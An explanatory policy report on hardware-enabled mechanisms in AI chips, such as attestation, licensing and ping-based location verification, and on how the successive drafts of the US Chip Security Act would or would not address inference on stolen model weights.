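# Hardware-enabled mechanisms that could govern AI inference as well as training

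## What the mechanisms are and why stolen weights test them

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in an AI chip, its firmware or the surrounding server that serve a policy purpose by reporting on or limiting the chip's use. One might show a regulator which country a chip is in, and another might slow the chip down when a permit expires. Governments took an interest because chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy data and algorithms across a border in seconds, but advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries. These chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

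Most policy that relies on chips concerns the making of large models. It has much less to offer once somebody steals a finished one.

### Training, inference and weights

An AI model is stored mainly as a long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. This requires accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) described training runs that link hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. O'Gara and colleagues (2025) gave more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a leading developer uses.

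Inference means running the finished model to produce output. The weights no longer change, and the chips exchange far less data with one another than they do in training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in service, says that training tends to stay on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while inference spreads over rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant sites. The same weights may stay at all of these sites through millions of requests, so a thief has many places to try to steal them.

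### What a chip already contains

The mechanisms build on features that leading AI chips already have in some form. One is signed firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The manufacturer digitally signs each version with a private key, and nobody without that key can make a valid signature. When the chip powers on, it checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and does not start if the check fails. Some chips also block a return to older firmware, which might have known flaws. A manufacturer can therefore add a policy function through an update, and the owner cannot simply delete it.

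The manufacturer also fuses a secret key into each chip during production, which allows the chip to perform attestation. The chip measures its own state, such as the firmware it has loaded, signs the measurements with its secret key and sends them out. The recipient uses the matching public key to check that the message came from that particular chip, running that particular firmware. The H100 has fused keys, signed firmware and attestation, as Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

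All this holds only while the key stays secret. An owner who extracts it can load it onto another device, which can then answer in the original chip's place. Chip companies designed these features largely for cloud computing, where the threat is usually another customer or an outside hacker. Under an export control, the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as he needs. Basic attestation also identifies only the chip and its firmware, so a regulator can't learn from it which model the chip is running.

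### Location checks, licences and meters

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. In the version that has drawn the most attention, servers in known places send the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. Inspections and owners' declarations serve the same purpose with less technology.

Licensing makes a chip's performance depend on a signed permission that expires. A meter on the chip counts down the work the licence allows. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until it receives a new licence. Intel already sells access to some functions of its processors through a licensing product, Intel On Demand.

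Usage metering produces a trustworthy record of how long a chip has run or how much it has computed. Cloud companies track chip-hours for billing, but a meter used for policy has to stay accurate even when the operator wants to falsify it. Some proposals also try to establish what kind of work the chip did, such as training or inference.

Everyday products contain similar mechanisms. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives several examples: iPhones block unauthorised applications, Google remotely checks that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. These examples show that the components work in mass production. They are weaker evidence that the mechanisms would stop smugglers or states, who would spend far more than a gamer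 to defeat them. CNAS warned that commercial versions do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

### Where the idea came from and who disputes it

Policy papers from 2023 and 2024 developed the idea, nearly all with training in mind. In Shavit's March 2023 design, firmware would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in a chip's memory. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records of its training runs. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the US Commerce Department, which administers export controls, asked in October 2023 for hardware features that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models" and suggested that it might exempt chips with such features from some controls.

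*Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms". It proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. CNAS estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Tim Fist, one of the report's three authors, also considered how models are used. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) quoted him on protocols that would let a developer deploy a model only after it had passed a safety evaluation.

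Two more designs followed in 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* described a minimal licensing scheme whose stated aim was to prevent unregulated training. A firmware update could deliver it to chips with common security features, potentially within a year. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposed a more ambitious system in which a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms found that most were still designed for training and that the literature had "not yet produced a comprehensive framework for inference-time compute governance".

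Meanwhile the political argument had moved to Congress, where a bill called the Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips. The bill has supporters in both parties. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, backed the bill.

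The main case against built-in controls comes from Nvidia, whose *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites as a precedent the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it never came into wide use. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones because, it says, users choose and control features such as remote wiping. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly rules out any requirement for kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia's objection is strong against a licence that can disable a chip from outside, but weaker against a location check that only reports.

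But suspicion alone can do commercial damage. PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any remote off-switch because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over the importers' infrastructure.

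There is now less dispute over whether location checks are technically possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that by 1 December Nvidia was requiring some overseas cloud companies to use its own tool for verifying chips' identity and location. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that location checks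 would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that their significant shortcomings had received too little attention.

### The stolen-weights gap

The dispute in Congress is about smuggled chips. Stolen models raise a different problem, which starts with how the law identifies a dangerous model.

Legal thresholds for AI models usually count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until its revocation in January 2025. It also covered computing clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the reporting threshold for models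 in about twelve days. Rules like these are based on the assumption that anyone who holds a dangerous model trained it, in a run too large to hide.

Theft breaks that assumption, because the thief has no training run to report or conceal. The developer has already paid for the computation, data and research that produced the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes the security researchers Nevo and colleagues as saying that in some cases a thief could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". Adapting the stolen model, for instance to remove its safeguards, may not expose the thief either. Ansari puts fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, at typically under 1% of the original computation, which is less than 10²³ FLOP for a model at the European threshold.

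This failure of training-based controls is the stolen-weights gap, and designers have known about it from the start. Shavit conceded in 2023 that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards, and he placed the problem "beyond the scope of this work". His point about consumer cards applies less to models too large for a gaming card's memory, but people can still copy the weights undetectably. Some later designs leave the gap open on purpose. For example, O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on how many chips can link together at high speed, which would obstruct large training runs but not smaller-scale inference.

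*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) offers a reason to worry less about stolen weights. Suppose the computation used for training stays at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the computation used for running models grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference. Running the stolen model at the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than training it did. This argument works for a thief who wants to run a rival service, but it is less reassuring about one who wants a modest number of copies for a few months of hacking. If inference does need that many chips, chip controls that cover inference also become more useful, because the thief would be short of chips.

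A thief can run stolen weights in three ways. He can buy chips openly in a country where their sale is legal, in which case they are where he declared them to be and his paperwork may be in order. He can rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, where the cloud company knows his account details, chip-hours and cluster layout, but ordinarily not his code or weights. Or he can use ungoverned chips, meaning any on which the mechanism in question is missing or does not work, such as older models or gaming cards.

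Two questions apply to each mechanism: would it reveal or stop inference, and could it tell stolen weights from any others? The second requirement is much harder to meet, because a stolen copy is identical to the one on the developer's own servers and a chip does the same arithmetic with both. Telling them apart requires something outside the computation, such as a decryption key that only the developer's approved chips hold, or a list of the models that a chip may load. A mechanism that can't tell them apart can still hinder a thief. For example, a smuggled chip that stops working when its licence expires can no longer run stolen weights or anything else.

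## The Chip Security Act, from May 2025 to December 2026

Location verification is the hardware-enabled mechanism closest to becoming US law. The Chip Security Act would make some form of it a condition of exporting advanced AI chips, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025. The first version also raised the possibility of checking what chips compute and of impairing smuggled ones. Either might have hindered a thief trying to use stolen model weights, but the June 2026 version mentions neither.

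### The bill as introduced

Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster wanted regulators to write two sets of rules, one for tracking chips and another to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced on 8 May 2025 as S. 1705, required only tracking. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the group, and Foster co-sponsored the bill.

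Cotton's bill had two stages. The first gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it within a foreign country. The bill identified covered products by their numbers on the export-control list, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Licensed exporters also had to tell Commerce promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

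The second stage could have gone well beyond location. Commerce and the Defense Department had a year to study further mechanisms, including ones to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. They had to examine "workload verification methods" (checks on the kind of computation a chip performs) and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce found any mechanism appropriate, it had to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years of finishing the study.

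These two study items mattered more for stolen weights than the location check did. A workload check might reveal that a data centre was running a large model when its owner had declared something else, although it could not show that the weights were stolen. A way to slow or disable smuggled chips would hinder a thief who relied on them. But studying these methods would not make them mandatory, and Commerce could have concluded that neither was ready.

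### What changed by June 2026

By 15 July 2025 the bill had a replacement text, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), in which old and new wording run together. It appears to delete both study items, since it renumbers the catch-all item that followed them. Huizenga also drafted an amendment, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to attach the Act to the defence bill for 2026, but the Act did not become law in 2025. He tried again with the defence bill for 2027, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026.

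| Provision | U.S. Senate bill, May 2025 | U.S. House draft, July 2025 | U.S. House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Not listed | Audits, company certifications, pings or others | Audits, company attestations, pings or others |
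| Study of workload checks | Required | Apparently deleted | Not mentioned |
| Study of modifying illicitly acquired chips | Required | Apparently deleted | Not mentioned |
| Later mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | No direction to require them | No direction to require them |
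| Explicit exclusions | None | Products not marketed for AI data centres | Chips inside the United States; products not designed or marketed for data centres |

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country Commerce adds. Under the June amendment, exporters could show in several ways that their chips had not gone to such a country. They could send auditors to the approved site to count the chips. A company headquartered in the United States could declare that all its chips were accounted for, if it kept continuous and secure control of them. The legal term for these declarations is "attestations", but they are company statements, not signed messages from a chip. Exporters could also use the timed-signal check, known as ping-based verification, or any other method Commerce accepted.

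Commerce would choose among these methods and could set different ones for different regions and companies. An exporter might therefore comply without any new function on the chip. If Commerce required only audits and declarations, the Act would create an inventory system with no hardware-enabled mechanism.

The audits may also be weak because, as Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, they need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the criticism rests on the Act's plain wording, which is also in the June amendment.

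Two less visible changes may matter more than the extra six months. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version required it only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce itself would send to Congress within 210 days of enactment. Commerce could therefore limit its own obligations by recommending little.

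The other change would let Commerce require location checks without requiring anyone to report failures to it. Cotton's bill obliged licensed exporters to report diversion and tampering. The March version still required Commerce to include a reporting duty in its final rule, covering chips whose mechanism could not confirm that they had stayed out of forbidden countries. The June amendment replaces "includes" with "may include" in the same passage.

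The later study remains, but in a different form. Commerce would have two years to complete the first assessment and would repeat it annually for three more. It would examine protections against tampering and "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation. That phrase could cover workload checks, or licences that a chip needs in order to run. But Congress would no longer direct Commerce to examine them, and the stated aims have shifted from preventing unauthorised use to detecting illegal diversion. Commerce would have to develop incentives for the industry to adopt any improvement it identified, but would not have to make adoption mandatory. If it did decide on a requirement, it would have another two years, so by Rehman's count better mechanisms might arrive only about four years after enactment.

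Under the amendment, the initial assessment must identify ways to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". Illegal access could include renting computing time remotely, so the word "accessed" is the closest the amendment comes to addressing who uses a chip. The binding requirement that follows covers only diversion.

Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Because it requires all three findings, the waiver is narrower than the power to recommend a weak mechanism.

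The optional powers would let Commerce verify a chip's ownership and location itself, keep a record of where every covered chip abroad was and who was using it, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips. Cotton's bill included the same powers but let Commerce demand information only from licensed exporters. Rehman wanted the record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify an international treaty. The record would also give investigators of a theft a list of who held large numbers of chips, but it wouldn't show what they ran on them.

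### Whether the bill forbids kill switches

Supporters answer Nvidia's complaint about kill switches by citing the bill's rules of construction, which set out how officials and courts should read it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund asserts that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

The June amendment states that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing makes it work only inside a permitted area. The section would therefore not instruct the Secretary of Commerce to require either one. This is weaker than a prohibition, which would need wording such as "the Secretary may not require".

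The distinction matters because Commerce has other powers. Under the fifth item in the same list, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to limit any other enforcement authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for export licensing. If the 2018 law already allows Commerce to license a sale on condition that the chip can lock itself abroad, the Chip Security Act would not take that power away. The Act's second stage also lets Commerce require enhanced mechanisms at its discretion, which means Congress has not directed it to do so. A court might still read the list as evidence that Congress did not want kill switches, so Commerce could expect a lawsuit if it used this Act to impose one.

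The list does not name backdoors or spyware. The nearest item concerns mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The July 2025 draft had the same phrase without "meaningfully", so the later wording gives Commerce more latitude to accept a small loss of security.

The rule on hardware has also changed. In 2025 the drafters ruled out any direction to mandate a "hardware-based" location mechanism, which might have excluded one that relied on the secret key inside a chip. The 2026 restriction covers only mechanisms that require physical changes to hardware, so it allows a firmware update that uses the existing key.

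The supporters are right that the Act does not require a kill switch, but its wording does not support their stronger claim that it bars limits on what a chip can do. The Act leaves Commerce whatever authority it already has to require expiring licences, which are one such limit. A bar on them would remove one way that chip controls might someday hinder the use of stolen weights.

The Action Fund also argues that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Commerce could run the system that way, but the power to keep a record of every chip's location and user would also allow a much more centralised system.

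### The vote, the cost and the lobbying

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said that a country exporting advanced chips needed confidence that they would not end up with the Chinese military. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the Trump administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. Their input may explain some of the softer wording, though he did not say which changes came from whom.

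The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 each per year, to write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could not also audit data centres around the world, so most of the checking would fall to companies.

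CBO's estimate leaves out the cost of building and running the mechanisms. Under the budget rules, a condition on an export licence does not count as a mandate on private business, so CBO counted only the duty on other companies in the supply chain to hand over information. It expected that duty to cost less than the $214 million threshold for private-sector mandates.

Chip companies objected more on grounds of feasibility, as the Semiconductor Industry Association did in March 2026. Trade associations have also argued that location technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the evidence the associations want could come only from the deployment they oppose. That reply is partly right, but a rule that started with one region or one class of exporter would also produce evidence, and the June amendment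 allows Commerce to begin that way.

The associations' more specific complaint was that air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, cannot answer a ping. Supporters reply that these sites could use audits or company certifications instead. That would allow the sites to comply, but it is a weaker check. A careful operator of stolen model weights would also have good reason to keep their machines offline.

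Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting the bill, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argued that it would make American chip companies more competitive and close loopholes, though a tracking requirement might also bring the six companies business. Shao (2026), in *Chip Wall*, a note in a New York University law journal, acknowledged that the bill may be well-intentioned but criticised its geolocation requirement.

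### The defence bill and its other chip measures

Unanimous committee support does not guarantee a floor vote. The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, is a safer route because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. According to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, legislators moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures to it, including the Chip Security Act, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

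The remaining obstacle was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the leaders needed.

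The compromise text was not public at that point, although Bloomberg expected it within days. The House Armed Services Committee's page for the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists only House texts. As of 6 December 2026, the June amendment is a guide to what Congress may enact, but the negotiators may have changed any of the clauses above.

The two companion measures deal with sales to China more directly:

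- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, according to Faisal.
- The MATCH Act, whose April 2026 text is the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would press allies to align their controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

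Two bills from 2025 took other approaches. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over customers in China, but Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have it removed from last year's defence bill. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward whistleblowers who report export violations. Foster has returned to his original idea. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, Newsroom America reported.

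### What the Act would do about inference

No version of the Chip Security Act contains a compute threshold. It applies to a covered chip in the same way whether the chip trains models, runs them or is unused. The Act therefore avoids the main weakness of rules based on FLOP, under which a chip used for inference may go unnoticed. Smuggling a chip to China is equally illegal whether it is meant for inference or training, and a location check is equally likely to catch it.

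But the Act would establish only a chip's location. A criminal group with stolen weights could buy chips openly in a country that is not a destination of concern, and those chips would pass every audit and answer every ping while running the model. If the group rented chips from a foreign cloud company instead, the company would also pass because its inventory would be complete. The Act does not cover gaming cards or chips inside the United States. AI OVERWATCH comes closer to covering rentals, but it is aimed at Chinese customers and would do nothing about stolen weights held by anyone else.

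The Act might help detect someone running a stolen model only if they used smuggled chips, and even then it would not stop them. The Action Fund itself stresses that a chip with ping software would keep processing AI workloads as designed after being moved. Commerce might learn that the chip was missing and could pursue the people who sold it. If enough smugglers lost their suppliers, fewer chips would reach China, and a thief there would have less capacity to run a stolen model. This would help indirectly, and how much depends on whether Commerce requires pings or accepts paperwork.

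Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three measures in the defence bill, as saying that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". That purpose has not changed since May 2025, but the redrafting removed the instruction to find out whether chips could also reveal other information or block some uses.

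## Ping-based location verification

The Chip Security Act names three ways to show where a chip is, and the ping is the only one that involves the chip itself. Computer scientists developed this kind of timing check mainly to find out whether cloud companies had moved customers' data to another country to save money, and chip smugglers have much more to gain from cheating than those companies do.

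### Why regulators would not rely on GPS

Satellite positioning is accurate to about three metres in good conditions. But data-centre walls often block the signals, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Later proposals for location checks build on a design in Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Brass and Aarne rejected GPS because a receiver calculates its position from unencrypted signals that anyone can imitate. One research team did so with about $200 of equipment. In 2013 another team steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

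Internet addresses and mobile-phone masts can also indicate a chip's location, but Brass and Aarne found them similarly easy to manipulate. A signal's travel time is harder to fake because the verifier measures it, and the chip's owner can't make the signal travel faster than light.

### From a reply time to a distance

The verifier sets up landmark servers at known locations. A landmark generates a random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.

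The challenge has to be random because an owner who could predict it could prepare signed replies in advance. The signature is necessary because an ordinary internet ping does not prove which machine answered. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) notes that ordinary pings also do not protect the timing from tampering, which has allowed attackers to forge locations.

The landmark then applies a simple formula:

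distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 100 km. A radio signal can travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to about 150 km. The vacuum figure gives the strict bound because no signal can travel faster.

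Suppose an owner declares that a chip is near Singapore, and the chip answers a ping from a landmark there in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 km of the landmark if the signal travelled through fibre, and within 300 km even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there unless someone has copied its key.

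Location is harder to verify over shorter distances. The table gives the minimum time a signal would need to travel between four pairs of cities. Brass and Aarne used the last three pairs as examples of places close to a border.

| Landmark and more distant city | Approximate distance | Minimum round trip in fibre | Minimum under the strict bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |
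| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Gdańsk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A chip in Gdańsk would have to reply to a local landmark in less than a millisecond to show that it was not in the Russian city of Kaliningrad. Many chips that are where their owners say they are could not reply that fast, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. They also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long on average as those between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

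A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip might be far away or close by on a poor connection. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

To remove some of the noise, an unsigned implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep only the fastest reply, since congestion can only add delay. The results from several landmarks each define a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. According to the plan, researchers have located computers to within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and in the United States with 450. The American result comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), whose method also tolerates some dishonest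 landmarks.

### The IAPS design and its cost

Brass and Aarne considered it difficult to find a chip that could be anywhere in the world, and they left several of the problems unsolved. They considered it easier to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country, because this takes only one fast reply from a landmark that is close enough. CNAS (2025) recommended a feature with this more limited aim, which would let owners prove their chips were not in China.

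For the easier task, Brass and Aarne proposed a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from the restricted countries. Each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia might need its own landmarks. The verifier would set a cut-off time for each area, and a chip that responded in time would pass. A late response would leave the chip unverified but wouldn't prove that it was in the wrong place.

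The cut-off for ping times can be based on the speed of signals in fibre or the speed of light in a vacuum. The fibre speed lets more honest chips pass, but an owner with unusually fast private connections might beat it. Nobody can beat the vacuum speed, but Brass and Aarne estimated from experiments with real ping times that using it might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases. This problem should be much smaller in a place like Singapore than in Seoul or Gdańsk, because a chip in Singapore has 17 milliseconds to show that it is not in Shenzhen.

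IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That now looks too low. IAPS's updated study, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), applies that figure to the firmware alone and adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Those amounts match the 100 to 500 servers, at roughly $25,000 each per year, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. According to Dalton (2026) in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, CSET's range starts at 39 servers, which would cost about $1 million a year at the same price.

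Even the highest of these cost estimates is small compared with the value of the smuggling that verification is meant to police. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) note in *5G CATS*, a paper on a radio-based alternative, that a single US indictment in October 2026 alleged that a Californian business had smuggled servers worth more than $300 million. But the estimates cover only firmware and landmarks, not the investigators who would have to follow up each suspicious reply.

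The firmware change would be modest. Chips with attestation already have a key and can sign messages, so the manufacturer would need to add a limited interface for answering pings from landmarks. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not think it would be much work for Nvidia. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that the change could take as little as six months, while major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years.

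Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could rent much of its network instead of building it. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". The prototype shows that the method can work on a chip already on the market, but not how the system would perform with hundreds of thousands of chips or against an owner trying to defeat it. Nvidia has since built its own location tool on the same principle.

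### How CSET compared pings with other methods

CSET's September 2026 report, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is the most thorough assessment of whether location verification is worth doing. It evaluates physical inspections, mail-in chip inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

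Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about some of the methods it rejected. They give their highest rating for effectiveness to random return requests, in which an owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They acknowledge that an owner might move the serial number to another chip, so embassy staff would need training to spot this. They rate video inspections lower and worry about AI-generated footage.

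CSET also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026). This is good evidence that pings are cheaper at large scale. But running more scenarios does not make the assumptions more accurate, and nobody has good data on how often smugglers would fool a ping. Feldgoise himself said that the amount of smuggling the checks would deter is "unknowable".

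Location pings and physical inspections work well together because each covers a weakness in the other. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro allegedly set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines already sent to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A dummy server can fool an inspector who is counting boxes, but it cannot sign a challenge. When a chip stops answering pings, an inspector can go and look for it.

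CSET recommended that Commerce first let companies choose their own method, then consider a single standard after a testing period. It wanted one body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after it had changed hands several times, and for reporting any that were not there. That body could be Commerce, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

The CSET researchers recommended that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would give the job to chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD. Manufacturers could probably start sooner because they control the firmware, but they would be gathering evidence against their own customers. CSET's arrangement is better suited to a system whose results may be used in court.

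CSET supports location checks only with serious reservations. Some export-controlled chips lack the protected area that the recommended system would use to prove a chip's identity. Chips can also lose their connection for innocent reasons. And a ping works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, it would not detect diversion during shipping or storage.

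### Slow replies, copied keys and silent chips

An owner can easily slow a chip's replies to a landmark, but that only makes the chip look farther from that landmark. A chip in Shenzhen still can't reply to a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds. If the owner delays every reply, the area where the chip could be may grow to cover much of the globe, which AI Frontiers describes as a warning sign in itself.

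This defence is weaker if the verifier tries to calculate a chip's exact position, because delaying some replies more than others could make the estimate wrong. The narrower IAPS design avoids this problem by treating each reply only as an upper limit on distance and not clearing a chip whose reply is late.

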